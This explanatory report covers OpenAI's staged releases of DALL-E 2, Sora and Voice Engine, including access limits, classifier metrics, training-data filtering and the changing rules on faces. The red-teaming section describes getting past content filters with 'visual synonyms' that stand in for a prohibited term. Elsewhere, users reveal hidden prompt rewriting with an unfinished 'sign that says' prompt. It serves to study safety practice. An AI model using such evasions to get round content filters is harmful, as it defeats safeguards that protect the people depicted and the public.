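# Phased access to image, video and voice generators: DALL-E 2, Sora and Voice Engine

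## What are these three systems, and what can a developer restrict?

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI introduced three systems that generate media. DALL-E 2 makes images, Sora made video until OpenAI withdrew it in 2026, and Voice Engine makes speech. OpenAI first gave a small group of people access to each system under special rules, then decided whether to let in more people, relax the rules, or change nothing. Phased access means releasing a system to successively larger groups or with successively fewer restrictions. OpenAI calls its own version iterative deployment, a term that also covers adjusting the safeguards after each stage. A research preview is an early stage in which selected people use a system under special rules.

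### The three systems

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from a written description, or prompt. It succeeded the first DALL-E of January 2021 and had four times the resolution, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*. One prompt returned four images. Users could also upload their own pictures and have the system edit them or produce variations on them, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). This feature matters a good deal when the picture shows a real person. Newer image models have since replaced DALL-E 2, and OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* to developers set its shutdown for 12 May 2026.

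Sora did the same for video. OpenAI showed it on 15 February 2024 with no plan for a broad release soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024), and released it that December. Users could generate a clip from text alone, animate a still image or extend an existing clip, and the released version made clips of up to 20 seconds. Its successor, Sora 2, added synchronised sound in September 2025. Six months later OpenAI announced that it was ending the whole product, saying it wanted to narrow its focus, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for developers.

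Voice Engine reads text aloud in a particular person's voice, using a single 15-second recording of that person (OpenAI, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, 2024). In 2024 OpenAI offered this capability, called voice cloning, only to a small group of partner organisations. Everyone else heard Voice Engine through preset voices that OpenAI chose and supplied. OpenAI now sells custom voices, each made for one customer. In 2025 it limited these to eligible customers (Salama, *Updates for developers building with voice*, 2025). Since October 2026 any developer can have a voice made from a written description (OpenAI, *Changelog*), but OpenAI still makes voices from recordings only for eligible customers and requires a second recording in which the speaker consents.

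### How noise becomes a picture, a film or a voice

All three systems use a technique called diffusion. To train an image model, engineers take a real picture with its caption and gradually add random speckles, called noise, until nothing else remains. They then train a neural network to reverse this process by estimating, from a noisy picture and its caption, which part is noise. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

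To make a new picture, the system starts with a prompt and an image of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the system subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner image back into the network. After many rounds, the noise has become a picture that fits the prompt.

In a video, a subject also has to look the same from frame to frame. If a model cleaned up each frame separately, a dog's coat could change after it walked behind a tree. Sora processed many frames together, cutting compressed video into small blocks that span both space and time. In *Creating video from text*, OpenAI said that processing many frames together kept a subject the same when it went out of sight.

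Voice Engine also starts with random noise and removes it step by step, until the sound is close to how the speaker in the sample would say the text. OpenAI does not retrain the model for each new speaker. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), OpenAI also disclosed that the six preset voices it gave developers in November 2023 came from 15-second samples by professional actors. Preset and cloned voices therefore come from the same model, and a product limited to six voices could imitate anybody if users were allowed to supply the sample.

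Because each run starts randomly, the same prompt gives a different result each time, and a prompt that gave a tester a harmless result may give the next user a prohibited one. Testers can therefore estimate how often a system fails, but they can hardly show that it never will.

### Five things to restrict

Some limits are built into the model. For example, OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, and putting them back would require retraining the model. Phased access mostly relies on limits in the service around the model, which a developer can tighten or loosen without changing the model.

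A developer can restrict who has access. In its 2024 preview of Voice Engine, OpenAI admitted only partners it trusted, and it barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. A developer can also open its own website or app at a different time from its API, the interface outside developers use to build a model into their own products. OpenAI ended the waitlist for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022) but opened the API five weeks later (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022). The gap was under a week for Sora 2, whose app opened by invitation on 30 September 2025 and whose API opened on 6 October, according to TechInformed.

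A developer can also limit how quickly it admits users. In May 2022, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. A weekly quota limits how many people can exploit a flaw before staff notice it, and it keeps the workload manageable for human reviewers.

Developers can also refuse certain inputs, such as face uploads, which are photos or videos of a person that a user gives the system to edit or animate. When DALL-E 2 entered its beta in July 2022, OpenAI rejected uploads that contained realistic faces, even from people who had full access to everything else.

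A developer can also block outputs after the system has made them and before the user sees them. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes automated child-safety checks that scanned Sora's finished videos at two frames per second and withheld any video they flagged as unsafe.

Finally, a developer can let people generate images, video or audio but restrict what they share. OpenAI asked the first DALL-E 2 users not to share images with photorealistic faces, meaning faces that could pass for photographs, whether or not the person exists. No technical barrier enforced this request. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that OpenAI changed its rule on such faces in June 2022.

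A developer can change these settings independently, so the word "released" can be ambiguous. On 9 December 2024 OpenAI opened Sora to adults with a paid ChatGPT subscription, everywhere ChatGPT was available except the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. But OpenAI noted in *Sora is here* (2024) that only a small group of early testers could use a real person's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. The Associated Press mentioned both the release and the limits on depicting people in its headline, *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

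### Red teams, system cards and provenance

A red team is a group that a developer asks to find harmful outputs and weaknesses in the safeguards, before or during release. For Sora, OpenAI recruited specialists in areas such as misinformation, hateful content and bias. They found that setting a prompt in a hospital or a fantasy world weakened the safeguards against sexual content. OpenAI then added more safeguards.

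Much of what outsiders know about such findings comes from system cards, which developers publish to describe a system's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), on the successor to DALL-E 2, covers outside red teaming, evaluations of key risks and the measures taken in response. The developer chooses what to test and what to publish, so if a card has no figure for a risk, readers cannot tell whether the developer never tested for it or withheld the result.

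Provenance is information showing where a file came from. OpenAI gave Sora videos a visible moving watermark by default and signed metadata under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. It also built an internal search tool for checking whether a video came from Sora. These measures help people identify a deceptive video but don't prevent anyone from making one. The watermark and metadata help only if they stay with the video, and a screen recording doesn't copy the metadata.

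### Recall and precision

Classifiers, models that sort prompts, uploads or outputs into allowed and disallowed, do most of the blocking. OpenAI still uses them on all three in its newer image generator, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. Recall and precision measure how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of violating items it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that actually violate the rule.

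Suppose the classifier checks ten videos, four of which break the rules. It flags three of those four, along with two harmless videos. Its recall is three out of four, or 75%, and one bad video gets through. Its precision is three out of five, or 60%, and two users wrongly lose a video. If OpenAI made the classifier stricter and it flagged seven videos, including all four bad ones, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 57%.

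Precision also depends on how common violations are, so it is easy to misread. Suppose the original classifier checks 1,000 videos, of which only four break the rules. It again catches three, so recall is unchanged. But if it still flags two in every six harmless videos, it now wrongly flags 332, and precision drops below 1%. Precision measured on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use, where violations are rare. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) pairs recall with a steadier measure, the share of harmless content that is not wrongly blocked. In the ten-video example, that share would be four out of six.

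### What kinds of evidence bear on a release

A developer deciding whether to widen access can draw on tests before release, data from early use, harm seen elsewhere, and users' requests.

In tests before release, the testers know the right answers, so they can measure recall. They can also try kinds of misuse that nobody should wait to see in real life. One success by a red team proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety, since the next person may try a different wording. Tests also cannot show how many people will attempt a given abuse, and their results hold only for material like the test material. For example, OpenAI's filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98% before Sora's release, but this was measured on about 500 synthetic prompts. When OpenAI announced Sora, it wrote that research and testing could not predict all the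 ways people would use or abuse the technology, and gave this as its reason for learning from real use.

By mid-May 2022, DALL-E 2's users had made over 3 million images. Jang reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. The 30% figure measures the systems' precision, but Jang gave no results from any check of unflagged images, so their recall is unknown. The low flag rate could mean that users behaved well or that the systems missed violations. The preview had also begun with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and their behavior is a poor guide to what a million strangers will do.

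Early use is better at showing whether a particular fix worked, and a developer that holds a system back gets little evidence of this kind. After early users flagged biased images, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that named no race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The starting figure would help in interpreting this result, because a twelvefold rise could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

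Harm from other companies' tools can fill some of that gap. In February 2024, a month before OpenAI announced its Voice Engine preview, the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator noted in *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Misuse of those tools is good evidence that people want to cause a particular harm and are able to. It doesn't show how much one more tool would add to that harm, or whether the new tool's safeguards would have stopped the misuse.

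Users' requests are evidence of how a restriction hinders them. Artists with early access to Sora told OpenAI that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it, while keeping the C2PA metadata. The artists knew how the watermark affected their own work, but they had no special knowledge of how often others would pass off unmarked videos as real, and the people whom such videos might deceive or depict had no part in the request.

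### Main stages, 2022 to 2026

| Date | System | Stage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Research preview for 200 people | OpenAI |
| 18 May 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Up to 1,000 new users a week | Jang |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Change to the rule on realistic faces | The Decoder |
| 20 July 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Beta; invitations to 1 million people begin | OpenAI |
| 28 September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | End of the waitlist | SiliconANGLE |
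| 3 November 2022 | DALL-E 2 | API opens to developers | OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Voice Engine | Preset voices in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | Voice Engine | Six preset voices for developers | OpenAI |
| Late 2023 | Voice Engine | Private tests with partners begin | OpenAI |
| 15 February 2024 | Sora | Announcement; access for red teamers and some artists | Axios |
| 29 March 2024 | Voice Engine | Announcement of the partner preview | OpenAI |
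| 9 December 2024 | Sora | Release to paying adults, with limits on depicting people | OpenAI |
| 30 September 2025 | Sora 2 | Launch by invitation | OpenAI |
| 6 October 2025 | Sora 2 | API opens to developers | TechInformed |
| 22 December 2025 | Custom voices | Broader access, for eligible customers only | Salama |
| 26 April 2026 | Sora | App and website close | OpenAI |
| 12 May 2026 | DALL-E 2 | Scheduled shutdown | OpenAI |
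| 24 September 2026 | Sora | Scheduled end of the API | OpenAI |
| 16 October 2026 | Custom voices | Voices from a written description open to all API customers | OpenAI |

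## Why did DALL-E 2 start with a few hundred users, and what justified ending the waitlist?

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to let in only trusted users at first. OpenAI did this in April, with room for about 400 people, and by the end of September anyone could sign up.

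DALL-E 2 was the first major release for which OpenAI used an outside red team. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company had made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex, its earlier models for text and code. The early red teams worked mostly by hand, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

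### What the testing turned up

Testers got past DALL-E 2's defences against requests for sexual images by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which describe something that would look like the prohibited picture without naming it. For example, a filter that blocks prompts about blood may allow a prompt about a pool of red liquid. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, but it could only cover synonyms that somebody had already thought of. With a few hundred known users, its staff had a reasonable chance of noticing when someone thought of a new one.

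The testers also had to examine inpainting, in which a user erases part of a picture and describes what should fill the gap. Ahmad and colleagues give it as an example of a new way of using a model that people have to test by hand, because developers have no reliable benchmark for it and too little experience to design one.

Stereotypes were harder to defend against because they appeared in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI gave examples in *Risks and Limitations*, the system card for the preview, and Vox reprinted its pictures of lawyers and flight attendants to illustrate gender and racial bias. The system drew flight attendants as women and judges as men, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant*. Prompt filters can't stop this, and trusted users get the same pictures as anyone else, so keeping the preview small only reduced the number of people who saw them.

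The system card also warned about deception. In an extract held by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that without sufficient guardrails, people could use such models to make deceptive content, and that this could affect how people judge the authenticity of content in general. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the research paper on DALL-E 2, states that the technology's images carry fewer signs of their origin as it matures, and that the new model was riskier than GLIDE, OpenAI's previous image generator.

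Their measurements support that comparison only weakly. When human judges picked the more photorealistic of two pictures, they chose the research version of DALL-E 2 over GLIDE 48.9% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so neither model was clearly more photorealistic. OpenAI trained a separate version for the public, for longer and on more images, and the judges didn't evaluate it.

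Ramesh and colleagues also wrote that the risks of an image model depend on the setting in which a developer offers it, including who has access. This is the basic argument for starting small, because a model with known weaknesses in its safeguards may be acceptable for 400 people but not for a million.

Some people thought OpenAI should not have launched even the small preview. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the launch to Vox, saying that a limited group of users would reveal problems nobody could predict. Vox replied that many of the problems were already known, and that this was a weak reason to launch before anyone knew how to solve them. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, said the field had no standard measures of bias. OpenAI also conceded in the system card that a harmless preview could still encourage others to invest in similar technology,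 and Brundage said some of OpenAI's own researchers wanted to release because others were catching up.

Brundage's argument works for unexpected problems, such as a new visual synonym, but less well for stereotypes, which OpenAI had documented before it admitted the first users. Early use could at best help test a remedy for stereotypes.

### Four hundred users or two hundred?

Vox put the preview at about 400 people, while OpenAI later wrote of 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* explains most of the difference by reporting that OpenAI capped the preview at 400 people and set aside 200 of those places for its own employees. OpenAI's figure of 200 therefore seems to exclude employees.

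Of the other 200 places, 165 went to "company friends", who included OpenAI board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of OpenAI's staff. Ten went to creatives, which left at most 25 for researchers. So artists and researchers, whom OpenAI named first in its later description, held at most 35 of the 200 outside places.

The choice of users affected what the preview could reveal. Friends and relatives of employees were well placed to report a biased picture or a filter that blocked something harmless, but they were much less likely to try to make pornography of a stranger or a fake news photograph. They were also limited to non-commercial use, which removed one more motive for misuse.

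OpenAI said it limited the preview to 400 people so that they would make few enough images for humans to review them and study misuse. Users had made 3 million images by 18 May, about six weeks into the preview, or roughly 70,000 a day. If each image took five seconds to review, about a dozen people working full time could have looked at all of them. In September users were making 2 million images a day, which would have taken nearly 350 people to review at the same rate. Well before then, OpenAI would have had to rely on software to choose which images humans saw.

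An invitation-only preview also disadvantages the people left out. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of users was not inclusive and could benefit some groups over others, but it judged that limited access was the right starting point overall. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same problem with red teams, whose members may get a head start in research or business.

The preview was still more cautious than OpenAI's release of GPT-3. OpenAI had let a limited group of vetted developers and companies use that model commercially while scholars were still studying its biases. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox the year before that perhaps this practice should change for future models.

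### Filtering the training data

Before the preview, OpenAI had also removed sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data to make the model less able to produce them, whatever the user typed. OpenAI described the procedure in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

Staff first wrote down what counted as sexual content or graphic violence. They collected a few hundred images that fitted each description and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. This first classifier made many mistakes, so they improved it by choosing more images for people to label.

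OpenAI chose these images in two ways. To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier to flag almost everything that might be a violation, then had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and the labels taught the classifier not to flag similar ones. To find violations that the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled data, and noted which known violations they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled images for ones that looked like those violations and had people label them too.

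Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier over the whole dataset, set to favour recall over precision, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something it has learned. The filter removed about 5% of the data, which is at least ten million images if the dataset held 200 million. Most of the removed images broke no rule.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. The filtered version generally made less explicit or graphic images when asked for them, but it also generated fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

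OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filter removed more images of women. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifier may also have been biased, and more likely to label a harmless image as sexual if it showed a woman.

To measure the effect, OpenAI counted certain words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, there would now be about 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man". This is a modest change in the data, much smaller than the near-disappearance of women from the pictures of chief executives.

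OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more in training, which is called reweighting, rather than putting the removed images back. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images then show cats. Counting each remaining dog image twice gives cats and dogs equal influence on the model again.

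In a real dataset nobody can list every group that the filter has thinned out, so OpenAI trained another classifier to work out the weights. It showed this classifier images drawn equally from the original and the filtered data, and had it estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the original. The weight of an image was then

*p* / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. In the example with cats and dogs, dogs are half of the original data and a third of the filtered data, so *p* for a dog is 0.6 and its weight is 1.5. For a cat, *p* is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

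OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A very good one might have learned to recognise exactly which images the filter removes. Since none of those images remained in the filtered data, it would not have given more weight to a harmless picture of a woman. A simpler classifier detects only that pictures of this general type have become rarer, so it gives them more weight.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. A version of GLIDE trained further with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples that OpenAI had found. This is fairly good evidence that reweighting removed most of the bias added by the filter. Reweighting was meant only to correct the filter's effects, and the unfiltered model had already drawn too many male chief executives.

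In 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual content for DALL-E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, because earlier models had sometimes reproduced a training picture exactly, which could expose a private photograph or infringe copyright. In a test with 50,000 prompts, it found a few hundred copies, all of pictures that had many near-duplicates in the data. The removal cut the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI then repeated the test and found no copies, even when it compared each new image with the entire training set. Human judges slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained on the smaller dataset. Of all the safeguards OpenAI described in 2022, this one has the most convincing published test, because OpenAI measured the same failure before and after the change and searched for cases the first method could have missed.

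### When did each stage begin?

When OpenAI ended the waitlist in September, it published a short history of the release that dates several of the next stages a month earlier than its original announcements did.

| Stage | Date in announcements at the time | Date in the September history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research preview | April 2022 | March 2022 |
| Up to 1,000 new users a week | 18 May 2022 | April 2022 |
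| Beta | 20 July 2022 | June 2022 |

The earlier announcements are more reliable than the September history. OpenAI's product page also gives July for the beta, and the September history dates the first DALL-E to December 2020, although OpenAI announced it in January 2021. The consistent one-month error looks like a clerical slip.

### May: counting violations

On 18 May, when the weekly admissions began, Jang reported that less than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images had been flagged as possible violations, and that about 30% of those flags had been confirmed. Confirmed violations therefore made up at most about 0.015% of these images, or 15 in 100,000.

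The Decoder applied this rate to all 3 million images and concluded that 450 of them had violated OpenAI's rules. But the rate covers only images that somebody downloaded or shared, and Jang did not say how many there were. If users downloaded or shared one image in ten, there were at most about 45 confirmed violations among those 300,000 images. The published rate does not show how many violations the other 2.7 million contained.

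Another reason to doubt the figure of 450 is that, according to Jang, OpenAI closed accounts after a confirmed violation. The preview had started with at most 400 users, so 450 violations would be hard to explain unless some people committed several before losing access.

The rate is more useful for estimating the workload at a larger scale. If users had downloaded or shared all of the 2 million images they made each day in September, and the May rates had still held, OpenAI's systems would have flagged up to 1,000 images a day. Reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 of those, or about 110,000 a year. At a minute per flag, two or three people could have done the reviewing, so by this measure growth to millions of images looks manageable.

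But this depends on the systems' recall, which is unknown. If recall was 90%, 300 confirmed violations a day would mean about 33 missed, and if it was 10%, 2,700 missed. The flag rate and the share of flags confirmed (30%) would be the same in both cases. The flag rate would even fall if the systems became worse at finding violations.

OpenAI had reason to suspect gaps in its safety review. Its safety analysts were mostly in the United States, and it selected them partly for their English, according to an OpenAI passage reproduced in Centific's *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem*. They were therefore less able to judge content from other countries, and even from some communities in the US. For example, an image that is an obvious insult in one country may look harmless to a reviewer in another.

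Checking a random sample of unflagged images would have helped a lot. Reviewers could have looked at 10,000 of them for five seconds each in about 14 hours. If they had found no violations, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of unflagged images broke the rules (the usual shortcut is three divided by the sample size). That limit is still twice the confirmed rate, so a larger sample would have been better, but even this one could have ruled out the possibility that the flags caught only 10% of violations. OpenAI may have done a similar check internally, but in May it published figures only for flagged images.

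The evidence was adequate to justify admitting an extra 1,000 users a week. The added risk was small, and OpenAI could slow down or stop if the flags increased. Jang said OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and became more confident in its safety system.

### July: a million invitations

On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waitlist, the sharpest increase in users during the release. At May's pace of 1,000 a week, inviting that many would have taken 19 years. That pace would have added only about 9,000 people in the nine weeks since May, though OpenAI may have sped up.

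The beta also removed the ban on commercial use. Users had told OpenAI that they wanted to put their pictures in children's books, newsletters and games, and OpenAI now let them sell what they made, including images from the preview. Each new user got 50 free credits in the first month, and each credit covered four images from a prompt. A million users could have made 200 million images that month without paying anything, compared with 3 million in the first six weeks of the preview. Additional credits cost $15 for about 460 images, or around three cents an image.

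OpenAI listed several safety improvements that it said drew on lessons from the preview. Besides rejecting face uploads, it now blocked attempts to depict public figures, and it said its content filters had become more accurate. It gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell how much the filters had improved. One listed change, removing the most explicit images from the training data, was apparently not new, because Ramesh and colleagues had already written in April that OpenAI trained the public version on data filtered for safety.

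Shortly before the beta, OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts that mention a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". This was the only improvement for which it published a result. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to report seeing diverse people after OpenAI applied the technique. OpenAI did not say how many users or prompts the evaluation included, or how it worded the question. It said that this and its other improvements had helped it gain the confidence to invite more people.

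Users soon worked out how the technique operated. When Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", it drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", as reported in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). OpenAI's software was probably adding words to the end of the prompt, and the model took them as the text for the sign.

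The test was useful because DALL-E 2 was bad at producing legible text. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that in his experience coherent words rarely appeared in its pictures unless they were in the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues had reported the same weakness. A legible "BLACK" was therefore unlikely to be an accident, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the explanation. When a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, using weights based on the world's population.

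This makes the twelvefold increase much less surprising, because software that adds "Black" or "female" to a request for a firefighter will produce more pictures of Black and female firefighters. The evaluation confirmed that users noticed the difference, but the model's own associations were unchanged and could still affect anything the added words did not specify.

Critics disagreed about how much this matters. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a sticking plaster that made the system seem less biased. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder thought it was better than nothing, since people see the output and not the process behind it, according to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. Fiesler's point is strong where the harm comes from seeing only white men as chief executives, but it doesn't address the secrecy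 that Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to. OpenAI had not told users that it was changing their prompts, and it refused to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

A later outside study casts doubt on how well the technique worked. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 generated white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. OpenAI had used "CEO" as an example of a prompt that the technique covered, so the technique either failed on that prompt or was not active for the requests that Luccioni's team sent. OpenAI applied it in the service around the model, so it may have covered some ways of accessing DALL-E 2 but not others.

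Even if the technique had fully succeeded, it would have been an odd reason to invite a million people. It made the pictures fairer to the people who appear in them, or who would otherwise be missing, but it didn't affect whether new users would try to make sexual or deceptive images, or whether OpenAI would notice.

### September: open sign-up

OpenAI ended the waitlist on 28 September, when DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million active users making over 2 million images a day. OpenAI wrote that learning from real use had allowed it to improve its safety systems, which made wider access possible. It said its filters were now better at rejecting sexual, violent and other prohibited content, and that it had new techniques for detecting and stopping misuse. It gave no measure of either improvement and did not update the violation figures from May. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist,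 tests API* pointed out that rival image generators with easier access had also appeared over the summer.

OpenAI also credited its users, especially artists, with helping to shape new features such as outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original edges. This is good evidence that early access improved the product, but it has little to do with whether the safeguards were ready for everyone.

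Ending the waitlist in September was a fairly small step, because most of the growth had come from the July invitations and OpenAI had already spent two months managing large numbers of users it didn't know. It did give up control over the pace of growth, so it could no longer hold back the next group of users if something went wrong. It could still close accounts and tighten its filters.

OpenAI could probably also judge the risks much better in September than in July. The preview had tested its safeguards on colleagues, friends and a slowly growing list of volunteers, while the beta tested them on more than a million people, some of whom must have wanted to break the rules. OpenAI could have compared flag rates before and after July, counted closed accounts, and checked samples of unflagged images. Good results would have been a solid reason to open sign-up. OpenAI published no such results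 with the announcement, so outsiders had to trust its claim that the safeguards still worked with so many more users.

Outsiders also could not tell what result would have made OpenAI wait. In May it said it would move faster as it gained confidence, and in July it said it had gained some, but it never named a violation rate or a level of recall that DALL-E 2 had to reach before the next stage. In their 2024 paper, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and accountability for the risks it uncovers, but DALL-E 2 went from 400 users to open sign-up without either.

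## How were DALL-E 2's rules on realistic faces loosened?

As OpenAI admitted more people to DALL-E 2, it changed what they could do with faces. It had several harms to consider. DALL-E 2 could invent people who fitted a stereotype, for example by always showing judges as men. It could make a deepfake of a public figure, which is a realistic picture of them doing something they never did. It could also alter a photo of a private person, for example to make a former partner look naked.

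These harms need mostly different safeguards. Blocking a list of famous names may prevent a fake picture of a president, but not a stereotyped picture of a judge or an edited photo of a former partner. OpenAI changed its rules twice in 2022. In June, it loosened one rule and tightened two others.

| From | Realistic faces of invented people | Public figures | Uploaded photos of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
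| April 2022 | OpenAI asks users not to share them | OpenAI blocks political figures | Users can edit them |
| 21 June 2022 | Users can share them | OpenAI also blocks celebrities | OpenAI rejects them |
| 19 September 2022 | No change | No change | Users can edit them if the person shown consents |

### April: a request not to share

Several red teamers had advised OpenAI to release DALL-E 2 without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI kept the ability but asked its first users not to share photorealistic faces. Jang explained in May that OpenAI was still working on the biases the model had inherited from its training data and had also asked users to flag problematic pictures. The Decoder gave a different reason, saying OpenAI feared fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians.

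Asking testers not to share pictures works much better against stereotypes than against fraud. A tester who asks for a nurse and gets a stereotype gains nothing by posting it and will probably comply, but someone who wants to fool people with a fake politician has to share the picture and will ignore the request. At this stage, OpenAI's software blocked only political figures, according to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. OpenAI relied on testers' good behaviour to prevent fake pictures of actors or singers.

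Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the request had limited the potential harm, but did not say how many testers had followed it. The claim is believable because most of the preview's testers were OpenAI staff and people they knew.

### June: invented faces in, real faces out

On Tuesday 21 June, OpenAI told its testers by email that they could now share realistic faces. It credited two new measures against deceptive content. DALL-E 2 now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, and it no longer accepted uploads of human faces, which had let testers try a new haircut on a selfie.

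This exchange was a sensible protection against deepfakes. An invented face belongs to nobody, so OpenAI could let people share such faces more freely if it kept real ones out. But neither measure addressed the concern about bias that Jang had raised a month earlier, since neither made DALL-E 2 less likely to depict a judge as a man. OpenAI introduced its remedy for bias in July, when it began adding words about race and gender to prompts. Testers could therefore share invented faces for about four weeks before the remedy was in place. This probably did little damage because the preview was still small, but OpenAI had justified lifting the rule with evidence about a different risk.

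The passages Vice quoted from the email describe the two measures but include no test results, so outsiders could not tell how often a request for a celebrity still succeeded.

OpenAI claimed more broadly on its product page that it had used advanced techniques to prevent photorealistic pictures of real individuals' faces. That would include private people whose photos were in the training data. A list of names can't protect them, because nobody would think to list them. Removing near-duplicates from the training data probably helped, because it made the model less likely to reproduce a training photo.

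The Decoder pointed out that neither measure covered misleading pictures of invented people. A picture of invented children in a war zone can mislead people just as well as a picture of a celebrity, because viewers don't need to recognise the children. OpenAI's content rules probably prohibited such a picture as deceptive, but its software screened for real people.

One user's experiment shows how easily this could happen. On 30 June Michael Green posted DALL-E 2 pictures that imitated well-known portrait photographers, beginning with Dorothea Lange, as Gizmodo later showed. Lange is famous for documentary photographs of poor Americans in the 1930s. Green labelled the pictures as experiments, but anyone could repost them without the label.

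### September: photos of real people return

On Monday 19 September, OpenAI emailed users to say that they could upload and edit faces again. It said many people missed using DALL-E to try outfits and hairstyles on themselves and to change the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had used it to help patients visualise results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI also said that its filters now rejected sexual, political and violent content more reliably, that it was working to reduce false flags, and that it had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

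The requests are good evidence that the June ban had a drawback. The surgeon's example is the most persuasive, since a patient in the consulting room can easily agree to the upload. But it comes from only one surgeon, and DALL-E 2 makes a plausible picture without any information about the operation, so the picture could give a patient false hopes.

Gizmodo, PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* and The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* all reported on the email, but none gave an error rate for the filters. OpenAI wrote that it was minimising the potential harm from deepfakes, but it published no measurements to support this.

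To support its claim about the filters, OpenAI also needed to report both recall and false alarms, because a filter can improve one by worsening the other. OpenAI could have settled the matter by collecting photos from volunteers, asking testers to try both prohibited and harmless edits, and publishing how many of each the filters stopped.

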